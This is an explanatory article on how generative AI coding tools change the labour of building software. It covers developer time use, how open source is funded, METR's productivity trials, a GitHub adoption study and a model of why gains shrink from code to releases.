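# How generative AI changes the labour and skill needed to build software, and the supply of software

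## How software is made and how open source is paid for

Software development is the work of designing, writing, testing and maintaining computer programs. Until recently people wrote the source code themselves, which is the programming-language text that gives a computer its instructions. Since 2022 generative AI, meaning models that produce text and code on request, has taken over a growing share of that writing. How much labour this saves depends on what other work a program needs and who does it. People who maintain open-source software, many of them volunteers, do some of this work. Anyone may read, use, change and share open-source software under its licence, and nearly every commercial software product contains some.

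### One small feature, from request to upkeep

GitHub, the site where many projects keep their code, published *The cost of saying yes has changed* in July 2026. The essay, by the engineer Dalia Abuadas, gives the example of a website that already records when each user was last active. Someone asks to show that time on the settings page. The request begins as an issue, an entry in the project's task list where people describe what they want and discuss whether to do it. In her example, the discussion alone takes forty minutes and ends in a guess of "a day or two", because nobody has tried the change.

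*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) lays out the following routine. The project's files and their history are kept in a repository. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a parallel copy of the code to work in without disturbing anyone else. The developer writes the few lines that fetch the stored time and print it on the page, adds a test (a short program that checks that the right time appears), and records the result as a commit, one reversible set of changes. The developer then opens a pull request, asking someone else to look at the change before it joins the project. The reviewer reads the altered lines and might ask what the page should show for a user who has never logged in. Once they agree, one of them merges the branch into the main version of the code. Later, a maintainer (someone who reviews changes, fixes faults and publishes new versions)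 bundles the merged changes into a release with a version number and a list of what is new.

Users get the feature only at this point, and work on it can continue for years. Someone has to respond when a user reports that the time is an hour off in Lisbon, repair the page when a component it depends on changes, and check that the feature complies with new privacy rules.

All of these steps take human time, and writing the code takes less of it than an outsider might guess. In *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent their previous week. Coding took about 11% of it, slightly less than meetings and messages (12%). Debugging, or finding the causes of faults, took 9%, designing new systems 6%, and reviewing pull requests 5%. Only 8% of the invited developers answered, all of them at one company and in the middle of a security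 push, so the exact figures are uncertain. But *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites two other surveys with similar results, which put active coding at 16%.

The number depends heavily on the definition. *Knowledge Activation* also cites a study whose figure is above 60% because it counts related tasks such as debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers reported spending 29% of the week writing code, 14% debugging and 10% running tests.

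The definition of coding limits how much time a tool can save. If coding takes up 11% of the week and a tool makes it instant, with everything else unchanged, the same work takes 89% of the time, so output rises by about 12%. A tool that also debugs and runs the tests covers work that fills over half the week in the sample of 21. If that work took no human time, output would a little more than double. No tool achieves this, because someone still has to say what they want and check the result.

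### Writing, reviewing and maintaining

AI has reduced the work of writing code more than any other part of making software. An agent can produce a first version of Abuadas's settings-page change in about the time it takes the team to start discussing it. The team can ship that version if it is four lines with a passing test. If the agent has altered the code that controls logins, the team has learned in half an hour that the request was bigger than it seemed.

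The time a reviewer needs to judge whether a code change is correct and wanted depends more on what the change affects than on how long it took to write. A change that displays an existing value is quick to check, but a change to who can see what, or to how long the site keeps its data, takes longer to check however tidy the code looks, because the consequences lie outside the altered lines. In *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025), 100 respondents reported a median of about three hours of review a week; 47% expected to spend more time on it in five years and 23% expected to spend less.

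Companies pay employees to review their colleagues' code, whereas an open-source reviewer may be a volunteer checking a stranger's work. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programmes, argues in GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) that the effort of preparing a contribution used to act as a filter, because people who made that effort had usually engaged with the project. Now anyone can generate a pull request in seconds, but reviewing one takes no less work than before. GitHub's *Welcome to Maintainer Month* (May 2026) quotes a maintainer who asked how much time to spend on a contribution that had taken its sender no time.

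Maintenance is harder to measure because it is done in small pieces over years. One of the few attempts to count it in hours concerns private forks, a company's own altered copies of open-source packages, which the company has to reconcile with each new version of the original. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey with 567 responses in which the average organisation kept 86 private forks and spent about 60 hours on each per release cycle, or some 5,000 hours in total. The Linux Foundation supports open-source projects and would like companies to contribute their changes rather than fork, and the respondents estimated their own hours, so the total is useful only as an order of magnitude.

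Many firms save time by not maintaining the open-source components in their software. Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026) reports that more than nine in ten of the commercial programs audited by Black Duck, a security company, contained components that were several years out of date or showed no recent development.

### Three generations of coding tools

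The first generative AI coding tools were autocomplete tools. GitHub launched Copilot, the first to be widely adopted, in June 2022. It reads the code around the cursor and suggests the next lines, which the developer accepts or ignores. After ChatGPT appeared that November, developers also began copying code to and from chatbots, and in September 2023 Copilot and its rival Cursor added chat to the editor.

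Supervised agents followed in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits several of them, runs the code, reads the errors and tries again. The developer watches, approves or rejects the edits, and remains responsible for adding the result to the project. Cursor and Copilot offer these agents in the code editor, while Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex also run from a command line.

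Autonomous agents work without a developer watching. On 19 May 2025 GitHub introduced one that developers can assign an issue to, as they would a human colleague. It works on a remote machine, where it finds the code, edits it, runs the tests and commits the changes to a draft pull request, then notifies the developer when it has finished. For the settings-page request, a person only has to write the issue and review the pull request.

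Demirer and colleagues classify the tools by the steps at which each one enters:

| Step | Autocomplete | Supervised agent | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | speeds up the developer | produces them; developer checks | produces them; developer checks some or none |
| Files | no role | produces them; developer checks | produces them; developer checks some or none |
| Commits | no role | speeds up the developer | produces them; developer checks some or none |
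| Pull requests | no role | speeds up the developer | produces them; developer checks some or none |
| Projects | no role | no role | no role |
| Releases | no role | no role | no role |

The empty bottom rows of the table help explain why, in their data, the gains shrink between code and release. The table is a simplification, as AI is now also used in review. By March 2026 Copilot did more than one in five code reviews on GitHub, according to BTW Media's *GitHub's AI value is measured at the accepted pull request*. But Copilot can only comment, and its reviews do not count towards the approvals a project requires before a merge.

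In late 2026 developers use all three generations side by side. The distinction between supervised and autonomous agents is less clear than it was, because Claude Code and Codex can work either way. Many programmers now have models write all their code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on software author Martin Fowler's website, dates that shift to November 2025 and adds that these programmers still review the code and care about its structure.

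Vibe coding is building software by instructing an AI agent, with little or no reading of the code it produces. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, coined the term in a post on X in February 2025. He described telling a model what he wanted, accepting every change unread, pasting error messages back in without comment, and letting himself "forget that the code even exists". He thought this was good enough for throwaway weekend projects. The term spread fast, and people began using it for all programming with AI. Within weeks, Willison (2025) objected to this broader use in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, arguing that if you have reviewed and tested the code and can explain it to someone else, you are doing ordinary software development. The narrow meaning is the more useful one. Vibe coding avoids the time and effort of reviewing code, and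 it lets people with no programming knowledge build things for themselves.

### Why most software rests on open source

Copying a program costs next to nothing, and one person's use of it doesn't get in the way of anyone else's. Economists call such goods nonrival. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, split the cost of an open-source package into two parts. The developer first pays to design, build and test it, without knowing how good it will turn out to be, and then pays a fixed cost to share it, which covers packaging, documentation and upkeep. In their model neither part grows with the number of users. (In life, more users do mean more bug reports and questions.)

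So writing the same thing twice is usually a waste. A developer who wants the settings page to read "active three hours ago" can install a free package that does the date arithmetic, and that package may install others the developer never chose. Black Duck's *Open Source Security and Risk Analysis* (2026), the audit behind the figures on outdated components, examined 947 commercial codebases between November 2024 and October 2025. Of these, 98% contained open-source code, and the average application had 1,180 open-source components, up from 911 a year earlier. The sample is not random, since Black Duck sells this kind of audit and many of the codebases come from companies going through a takeover, but 98% is high enough that a random sample would probably also show open-source code in most commercial codebases.

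Few open-source projects are widely relied on. Koren and colleagues count about 125 million repositories on GitHub, but only 10.32 million have ever received a star, the site's mark of approval. Tim Mackey of Black Duck told Help Net Security that teams of fewer than five people maintain the vast majority of open-source projects, though this is an expert's impression, not a count.

The best-known estimate of open source's value is *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, sponsored by the Linux Foundation. Whitacre (2024) sets out its arithmetic in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*. Rewriting the most widely used packages once would cost about $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion. The second figure is roughly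 2,000 times the first because software is nonrival, meaning one company's use of a package doesn't prevent others from using it. Companies spent about $3.4 trillion on software in 2020, so adding the $8.8 trillion gives $12.2 trillion. This is the basis for the claim that firms would spend 3.5 times more on software if open source did not exist, although the sum actually gives about 3.5 times *as much*.

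Whitacre, who then worked at the software company Sentry, objects that if the free packages vanished, some companies would sell replacements and the others would buy them. An appendix to the paper works through that case and arrives at $177 million, which would leave total spending almost unchanged. He is right that thousands of firms would not each rebuild the same package, but the $177 million he prefers is less than a twentieth of what the paper says the packages would cost to write once, and no seller would enter a market on those terms. The 3.5 figure is therefore better read as a measure of the labour that firms are spared than as a forecast of what they would pay. Even on that reading, the paper's estimates run from $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion, as Wladawsky-Berger reports. They also rest on the state of software in 2020, before any of the tools described above. Cheaper code reduces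 the cost of replacing a package much more than the cost of maintaining the replacement.

### How maintainers earn

Since anyone may copy the package, its authors can't easily charge for copies. Koren and colleagues describe the main ways they benefit indirectly. Downloads and stars on a well-known project build its author's reputation and help them get hired. Some maintainers sell consulting and support to companies that found them through the documentation. Others keep the core free and sell additions, such as extra features for large firms or a hosted version that customers don't have to run themselves. People who contribute only occasional changes have similar motives, and Wolf adds learning.

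Companies often pay their own staff to work on open source projects they depend on, and this time is the largest measured contribution to open source. Carter and Woodward (2024), in *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024*, surveyed 501 organisations and estimated from their answers that organisations invest about $7.7 billion a year in open source. Labour by employees and contractors made up 86% of this. Money made up the other 14%, and only 4% of that money went directly to maintainers. The total is uncertain because many organisations could not say how many hours their staff put in.

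Sponsorship is small by comparison. Donors have given more than $100 million through GitHub Sponsors since it opened in 2019, according to GitHub's *$100 million for open source* (July 2026). That averages about $1,400 for each of the 70,000 recipients over seven years. Giving has sped up, and the latest $10 million arrived in five months, but a year at that rate would still equal about 0.3% of Carter and Woodward's estimate. A few people do live on sponsorship. Caleb Porzio, who maintains the web-development tools Livewire and Alpine.js, says sponsors let him quit his job.

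These rewards differ in how much they depend on engagement, the direct contact between users and a project through documentation visits, bug reports and questions. A salaried employee is paid whether or not anyone reads the documentation, but consultants and companies selling a paid version find customers among its readers. When an agent chooses and installs the package, the user may never read the documentation, which is why Koren and colleagues argue that vibe coding could shrink open source even as more people use it.

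## METR's trials of experienced open-source developers

METR, a non-profit research group that measures what AI systems can do, has run two trials that directly test how much time AI saves people who work on established open-source projects. Developers could use AI for some of their work but not the rest, and METR timed both. In the first trial, in early 2025, developers took longer when they could use AI. This surprised nearly everyone, including the developers, but newer tools have since overtaken the ones they used. The second trial, which began that August, suggests that AI saved time, but METR does not trust the estimate because by then so many developers disliked working without AI.

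### The early-2025 trial

Earlier experiments had mostly found large productivity gains. In Peng and colleagues (2023), for example, developers with AI wrote a basic web server 56% faster than those without it. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) doubted that such results carried over to real work, because a web server is a common exercise and the models had probably seen many like it in training. Other studies looked at real work but counted lines, commits or pull requests. AI can increase all of these without getting more done, by writing wordier code or leading people to split one change into several.

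METR therefore set the work in advance and measured only how long it took. It recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. On average, they had spent five years on their project and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each developer listed real issues from their own project, such as bug reports and feature requests, and broke up any likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly assigned each issue, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. When it was forbidden, they could not use even generative autocomplete. They typically recorded their screens, submitted the result to the project as an ordinary pull request, made the changes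 the reviewer asked for, and reported the total time.

No developer did the same issue twice, so METR compared the average time for 136 issues where AI was allowed with the average for 110 where it wasn't. The issues with AI allowed took 34% longer. By chance, random assignment had put slightly harder issues in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and adjusting for this lowered METR's estimate to 19%. The confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, runs from 2% to 39% longer.

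Before they started, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%, but it had actually increased it by about 19%. METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists to predict the result, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers could predict fairly well which issues would take longer (the correlations between forecast and actual times were around 0.6), but they misjudged how AI affected their speed. This helps explain how a slowdown could happen at all, since they were free not to use AI and presumably would have stopped if they had noticed it was slowing them down.

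### Where the extra time went

METR's staff labelled what the developers were doing in the screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent more of it writing prompts, reviewing and cleaning up AI output (about 9% of their time) and waiting for the model (4%). They also spent somewhat more time idle.

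The developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI-generated code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One reported losing at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before undoing everything and writing the change by hand.

The slowdown was larger on issues where developers rated themselves expert. One of them said of a very specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me". Another, who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer records a change), estimated that AI had saved three hours. Maintainers of old projects also know a lot that nobody has written down. One participant described a line that has to stay because of an odd case of backwards compatibility. The developer knows this from the data that will pass through the code,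 and it is very hard to put all of that into a prompt.

The trial itself might have caused some of the slowdown. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible causes and found evidence for five, all related to over-optimism, the developers' expertise, the projects or the tools' unreliability. Inexperience with Cursor does not seem to be another cause. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours. Developers may also have done more on each issue when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work, but a difference that large could easily be chance in so small a sample, and the developers who admitted to doing more than planned were slowed less than the others. Some participants also said that being in a trial had led them to use AI where it made no sense, and METR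 could not determine how much this contributed to the slowdown.

The trial had only sixteen developers, and a repeat could have come out differently. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a re-analysis, assumes that average effects vary across similar trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. On that assumption, the probability that AI slowed such developers down is between 66% and 79%, and a new trial could find that they take anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more with AI. Most of the width of that range comes from the assumption. Still, the re-analysis gives good reason not to treat the 19% slowdown as a fixed figure, even for early 2025.

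METR did not present the 19% slowdown as a general measure of AI's effect on programming. It noted that the result does not cover new projects, unfamiliar code or better models. It also cited early evidence that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working alone as an agent, could often write the core of a change on some of the same projects, but left out documentation or tests or did not follow the project's style rules. The trial took place in the conditions least favourable to AI and used the first supervised agents. GitHub's autonomous agent appeared only as the trial was ending. The 19% figure therefore describes a short period that is now over, not AI's current effect on programming.

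### The second trial and the missing tasks

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and more developers. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, some of them from smaller and newer projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. The procedure was much the same, but METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results in February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took returning developers 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and newcomers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither group shows a clear gain on these numbers alone. The returning developers' result is still far from the 19% increase in task time that the full group of 16 had shown. METR thinks AI was probably speeding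 developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this mainly on conversations with participants and calls the trial "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

The problem is a selection effect, which distorts a result when the people or tasks measured differ systematically from those left out. Agents such as Claude Code and Codex spread among open-source developers during 2025, and a growing share said they would not want to do half their work without AI, even for pay. The developers who turned the trial down probably gained the most from the tools. One original participant felt torn when asked to return, wanting to help update the figure but enjoying AI too much to give it up.

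Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would otherwise take 20 hours.

An invented example shows how this affects the estimate. A developer has ten tasks. Eight are small fixes in familiar code that each take 2 hours by hand and 1 hour 45 minutes with AI. The other two are tedious conversions of old code that each take 8 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI.

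| Tasks | Time by hand | Time with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small fixes | 16 hours | 14 hours | −12.5% |
| Two conversions | 16 hours | 4 hours | −75% |
| All ten | 32 hours | 18 hours | −44% |

If the developer submits everything, the trial should find a saving of about 44% of total hours. If the developer keeps the two conversions back, the trial finds 12.5%, and nothing in its data gives the omission away. (METR's method works with proportional changes, so the two big jobs weigh less. On that basis the full set shows a saving of about 32%, and the submitted set still 12.5%.)

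In this example the comparison is still fair for the eight tasks that remain. It is a worse problem when developers drop tasks after the coin toss, as some did. Developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. The abandoned tasks are likely to be the ones that take longest without AI, so the data leave out those times and AI looks less useful than it is.

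The pay cut from $150 to $50 probably made all this worse, because it gave developers less reason to spend an afternoon on something an agent could do. METR thinks the developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more than the pay cut.

The recorded times are also unreliable because developers often work on something else while an agent runs. A task done with AI looks slower if they count the whole wait than if they count only the time they spent on it themselves. In a separate note from the same month, METR (2026) estimated time savings from 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff. The person with the largest savings ran more than two agents at once on average, while the other six mostly ran one. Seven people are too few to establish a cause, but the pattern suggests that a trial in which developers finish issues one at a time misses part of the gain.

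One distortion may instead make AI look better. *Cyborg evals*, an essay on the difficulty of getting human baselines, argues that engineers who have grown used to AI are now slower without it than engineers were before the tools existed. If so, the tasks done without AI in the second trial took longer than they would have in 2021. This would inflate an estimate of how much AI has reduced the labour needed to build software, but it belongs in an estimate of how much slower developers would be today if they lost the tools.

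METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers, and the evidence mostly supports that. The refusals and withheld tasks all come from people who expected AI to help a great deal. But the first trial showed that such expectations can be unreliable, so the amount of help people expected is a poor guide to how far the true values exceed the estimates.

METR listed several alternatives to the design, including shorter experiments with higher pay and randomly assigning each developer, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Assigning by developer would stop people from withholding tasks but make the refusals worse. Another option is to drop random assignment and study records of ordinary work, as Demirer and colleagues do for 100,000 GitHub developers and several large companies do for their own staff.

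### Asking people instead

Between February and April 2026 METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. Unlike a trial, the survey did not require anyone to work without AI. The median respondent said AI had sped up their tasks threefold. METR also asked in three ways how much more *valuable* their work had become. One question was how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. The median answers to the three questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

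People can give both answers honestly, because AI changes which tasks they take on. METR (2026) works through the arithmetic in a note on task substitution. Suppose an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on documents, which take an hour each, and half on pull requests, which take five hours each by hand. AI cuts a pull request to one hour and does nothing for documents. The engineer keeps dividing the day equally, and so goes from four documents and 0.8 of a pull request a day to four documents and four pull requests. There are then three ways to state the gain:

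- The old day's work now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, so on the old tasks the engineer gets through 67% more per hour.
- The new day's work would have taken 24 hours by hand, so on the new tasks the engineer is three times as fast, a gain of 200%.
- If the value of a day is the square root of documents times pull requests, a formula that rewards a balance of the two, it has risen by 124%.

METR shows that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value always falls between the other two. Someone who estimates how long a month of work done with AI would have taken without it is working out the largest of the three figures, because that work includes things they would never have done by hand. METR calls a job that people do only because AI has made it quick a "Cadillac task". In the Claude Code sessions, one staff member judged that about three and a half of eight pull requests would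 not have existed without AI. These made up nearly half of the estimated time saved on the eight, if every hour the work would have taken by hand counts as saved. The estimates from those sessions ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, and METR regards them as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

METR doubts the survey's value figures too. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may have unusually strong views about AI. Seven respondents claimed gains of at least tenfold on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees gave the lowest value estimates of any group. They may be better calibrated because they know about the first trial, or they may be overcorrecting for it. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

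Survey respondents put their gain from AI in March 2025 at a median of 1.3 times. Developers in the first trial had expected about the same gain, but measurements in those same months showed that AI slowed them down. The median survey respondent put the gain at 2 times in March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later. Subtracting the 40-point error found in 2025 would not correct the 2026 answers, because many respondents write smaller and newer programs than the maintainers in the trial, so AI may well have helped them more. METR considers averages this high plausible, but also thinks people might have given lower numbers if they had thought about the questions for longer. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, reached a similar figure by inferring from an eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic that its researchers' output had more than doubled. Some of his colleagues dispute this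 conclusion.

METR has since returned to experiments, with a design that avoids the refusals. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from the end of November in which every participant was asked to spend eight hours making a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model further training, run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or Fable 5. People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which makes them 1.8 times as fast. Because everyone does the same task with AI, participants can't hold back the jobs where AI helps most, and none of them has to work by hand. But the 1.8 compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how much time either saves over working without AI.

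## From lines of code to releases among 100,000 GitHub developers

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem that spoiled METR's second trial, because nobody has to give up AI to take part. But developers choose for themselves whether to use the tools, so researchers need a fair comparison group. Demirer and colleagues attempted such a comparison in May 2026 with data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They estimate that the three generations of tools together multiplied commits by 2.8 and releases by only 1.3.

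### Comparing each adopter with a developer from the year before

The study combines public GitHub records of each developer's commits, pull requests and releases with confidential records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, of who had used Copilot and when. For other companies' tools, it relies on public traces. Claude Code, for example, reads a file named CLAUDE.md at the start of a conversation, so the study treats a developer's first commit to such a file as the date of adoption. The sample includes about 14,000 people who adopted autocomplete in 2022. For 2025, it includes about 5,000 who adopted Copilot's supervised agent, 17,000 who adopted Claude Code, 41,000 who adopted Codex and 57,000 who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, with some people counted under several tools.

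People often try a new tool when they are starting something, so adopters' output might have risen anyway. The study therefore compares adopters with developers from a year earlier who were just as busy as the adopters were on the day of adoption. Developers from the same year would have been a less reliable comparison, because by 2025 many people with no public trace of AI use were using it in private.

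Suppose a developer first commits a CLAUDE.md file on 10 June 2025. Among developers who opened a pull request on 10 June 2024 and never visibly adopted any of the tools, the study picks the one whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks is closest. It follows both for 30 weeks, dividing each person's weekly output by their own average before the adoption date. If the adopter goes from 3 commits a week to 6.6 while the match goes from 3 to 3.3, the adopter has gained 120% and the match 10%, so the estimated effect is 110%.

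Before the adoption date, the two groups followed parallel trends on every measure. Output then rose sharply as people experimented. Commits, for instance, rose by 259% in the first week with a supervised agent. The analysis therefore relies on weeks 21 to 30, after the initial excitement had worn off.

They also ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. GitHub Pro is a paid subscription with extra collaboration features. Docker packages a program with everything it needs to run, and they could date its adoption, like Claude Code's, by the first commit of a particular file. If the method mistook bursts of enthusiasm for productivity, both tools would appear to raise output for months. Instead, both produced a big early spike that faded within about five weeks. By weeks 21 to 30, GitHub Pro's effect on commits was 14%, too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and Docker's was 23%. Docker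 may really help people work faster, so they treat 23% as the most that enthusiasm alone could explain. Subtracting all of it from the effect of supervised agents still leaves 86%.

### More commits with each generation

Autocomplete raised weekly commits by 36% and supervised agents raised them by 109%. Autonomous agents made commits of their own equal to 34% of the developer's previous output. The paper adds these gains and rounds the running totals to 40%, 140% and 180%.

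The 180% adds up gains from different people, because no group of developers was observed through all three stages. Those who adopted autocomplete in 2022 had been making about 18 commits a week, and those who adopted agents in 2025 about 6. Each percentage is also an average over individuals, so going from one commit a week to two counts as much as going from 100 to 200. Less active developers had larger gains. Among adopters of supervised agents, the tenth with the most prior commits raised their combined commits by only 12%, so total output rose by much less than 109%.

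Only the autocomplete estimate can be checked against experiments. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, Cui, Demirer and colleagues found that those randomly given AI code completion completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10 points, so the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from about 6% to 46%. That range includes both the 36% estimate for commits and the 11% that Demirer and colleagues found for pull requests, which are arguably closer to a completed task. The experiments support the claim that autocomplete helped, but they provide little evidence about which figure is right.

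The effect on commits was 199% for Claude Code, 94% for Codex and 43% for Copilot's supervised agent. It is unclear how much of this difference comes from the tools and how much from the people who picked them, because Claude Code's command line may have attracted more expert programmers.

The paper has better evidence on why the effect grew over time. It isolates developers who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release in February 2025, so that weeks of experience line up with calendar dates. For this group, the effect fell from its early peak, held steady while Opus 4 and then Opus 4.1 were Anthropic's leading models, and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose underlying model did not change during the period studied, show no such rise. Better models therefore seem to explain the growth more than practice does. The timing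 also matches the account on Martin Fowler's website, which dates the shift to fully model-written code to the same month. Sarkar and Melas-Kyriazi, cited in the paper, found that developers sent 44% more messages a week to the agents in Cursor after Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came out.

The records stop in March 2026. Much of the follow-up predates Opus 4.5, and developers now use even stronger models, so the 109% probably understates the effect of supervised agents on the same people today.

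### How the gains shrink on the way to a release

Commits are an early step in the process of releasing software. Demirer and colleagues measured six steps in that process, and the table shows the change in each during weeks 21 to 30, with Docker for comparison.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents (their own work) | Docker (no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | +183% |
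| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +68% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +23% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +22% |
| Repositories touched | +14% | +26% | +14% | +4% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +12% |

Autonomous agents increase the number of pull requests by a larger percentage than the number of commits because they open pull requests themselves. The study does not report their effect on releases because a release belongs to a whole repository, and the agent's share can't be separated.

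Wordier code and changes split into more commits can inflate such counts, as METR warned. The GitHub study found that the average commit did not get shorter after adoption, so splitting does not explain the rise in commits.

Commits and pull requests got much longer. Users of supervised agents changed about 8.4 times as many lines in about 1.65 times as many pull requests, or roughly five times as many lines per pull request. This last figure is rough because the other two are averages of individual changes. A reviewer who reads every line therefore has more pull requests to read and far more text in each one.

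The 20% rise in releases is an average across users of different tools. Releases rose 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and 38% for those who adopted GitHub's autonomous agent, counting only their human work. They were roughly unchanged for people who adopted Codex or Copilot's supervised agent. Codex users nearly doubled their own commits, but the projects they worked on released no more often.

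### A model of the bottleneck

The paper explains the shrinkage with a model in which software passes through the six steps in the table. Each step combines the output of the previous step with human work, such as grouping changed files into a sensible commit or, later, deciding whether the project is ready to ship. If a tool multiplies the code but people do the same amount of work at the next step, output there rises by less, and by less again at the step after that. Economists call this the weak-link argument, because the step that improves least holds back the whole chain.

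Two numbers determine how much of a gain gets through a step. The first, *w*, measures how heavily the step relies on the previous step's output. If *w* is 0.75, a 1% rise in incoming code raises the step's output by about 0.75%, and a 1% rise in human work there raises it by about 0.25%. The second, *s*, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *s* is above 1, plenty of code can make up for scarce reviewing. When *s* is close to 0, the step needs the two in nearly fixed proportions, so extra code adds little output without more reviewing.

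If output at one step grows by a factor *G* while human work at the next step stays the same, then

gain at the next step = [*w* · *G*^*r* + (1 − *w*)]^(1/*r*), with *r* = (*s* − 1)/*s*.

The paper uses *w* ≈ 0.75 and *s* ≈ 0.25, the values that best reproduce the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing lines. This makes *r* −3. Autocomplete users changed 228% more lines, so *G* is 3.28. Raised to the power −3, that is about 0.028. Multiplying by 0.75 gives 0.021, and adding 0.25 gives 0.271. Raised to the power −1/3, this becomes 1.54, so the formula gives a 1.54-fold rise in files. Using 1.54 as the new *G* gives 1.30 for commits, and repeating the calculation gives 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for repositories and 1.09 for releases.

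As *G* grows without bound, the first term in the brackets shrinks to zero, leaving 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Even unlimited lines of code would therefore raise the number of files by at most 59% and releases by at most 9.5%. Autocomplete already raises releases by 9.1%, so on these numbers, writing code even faster would add little more on its own.

The authors then applied the formula to supervised agents, as though these also helped only with writing lines.

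| Step | Autocomplete: formula | Autocomplete: measured | Supervised agents: formula | Supervised agents: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 1.54 | 1.51 | 1.58 | 2.87 |
| Commits | 1.30 | 1.36 | 1.32 | 2.09 |
| Pull requests | 1.19 | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.65 |
| Repositories | 1.13 | 1.14 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Releases | 1.09 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.20 |

For files, commits and pull requests, the formula accounts for only about a third of the gain from supervised agents. The authors infer that these agents also help directly at the later steps, for example by editing several files at once or summarising changes for a reviewer.

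A tool's effect on releases therefore depends heavily on the step at which it enters. With the same *w* and *s*, unlimited commits would raise releases by 20%, and unlimited pull requests by 32%. An agent that makes a modest improvement near the end of the chain can raise releases more than one that writes unlimited code.

### How firm the bottleneck is

The ceiling depends strongly on *s*. If *w* stays at 0.75 but *s* is 0.5 instead of 0.25, unlimited code can raise the next step's output fourfold instead of 1.59-fold. If *s* is 0.75, the limit is 64-fold, and if *s* is 1 or more, there is no limit. The estimate of *s* comes from fitting two parameters to five data points, assuming that both stay the same at every step. The paper describes the model as highly stylised and its parameters as suggestive.

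The estimate of *s* also depends heavily on line counts, the least reliable measurement. A low *s* means that most of the loss happens at the first step, so the estimate of 0.25 comes mainly from the drop from 228% more lines to 51% more files. But people who adopted Docker, which writes no code, changed 183% more lines. Those who bought GitHub Pro changed 179% more, though the GitHub Pro estimate is very imprecise. The line counts must also include a lot of text that nobody typed. Before they adopted autocomplete, the developers averaged more than 42,000 changed lines a week, while the median was about 2,200. Generated files and bulk imports are the most likely reason for the difference.

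If autocomplete had doubled the lines of code people wrote, instead of more than tripling them, *w* = 0.63 and *s* = 1 would match the other five measurements as closely as the paper's own values do. At *s* = 1, there is no ceiling on the gains. The data therefore support shrinking gains at each step much better than they support a hard limit.

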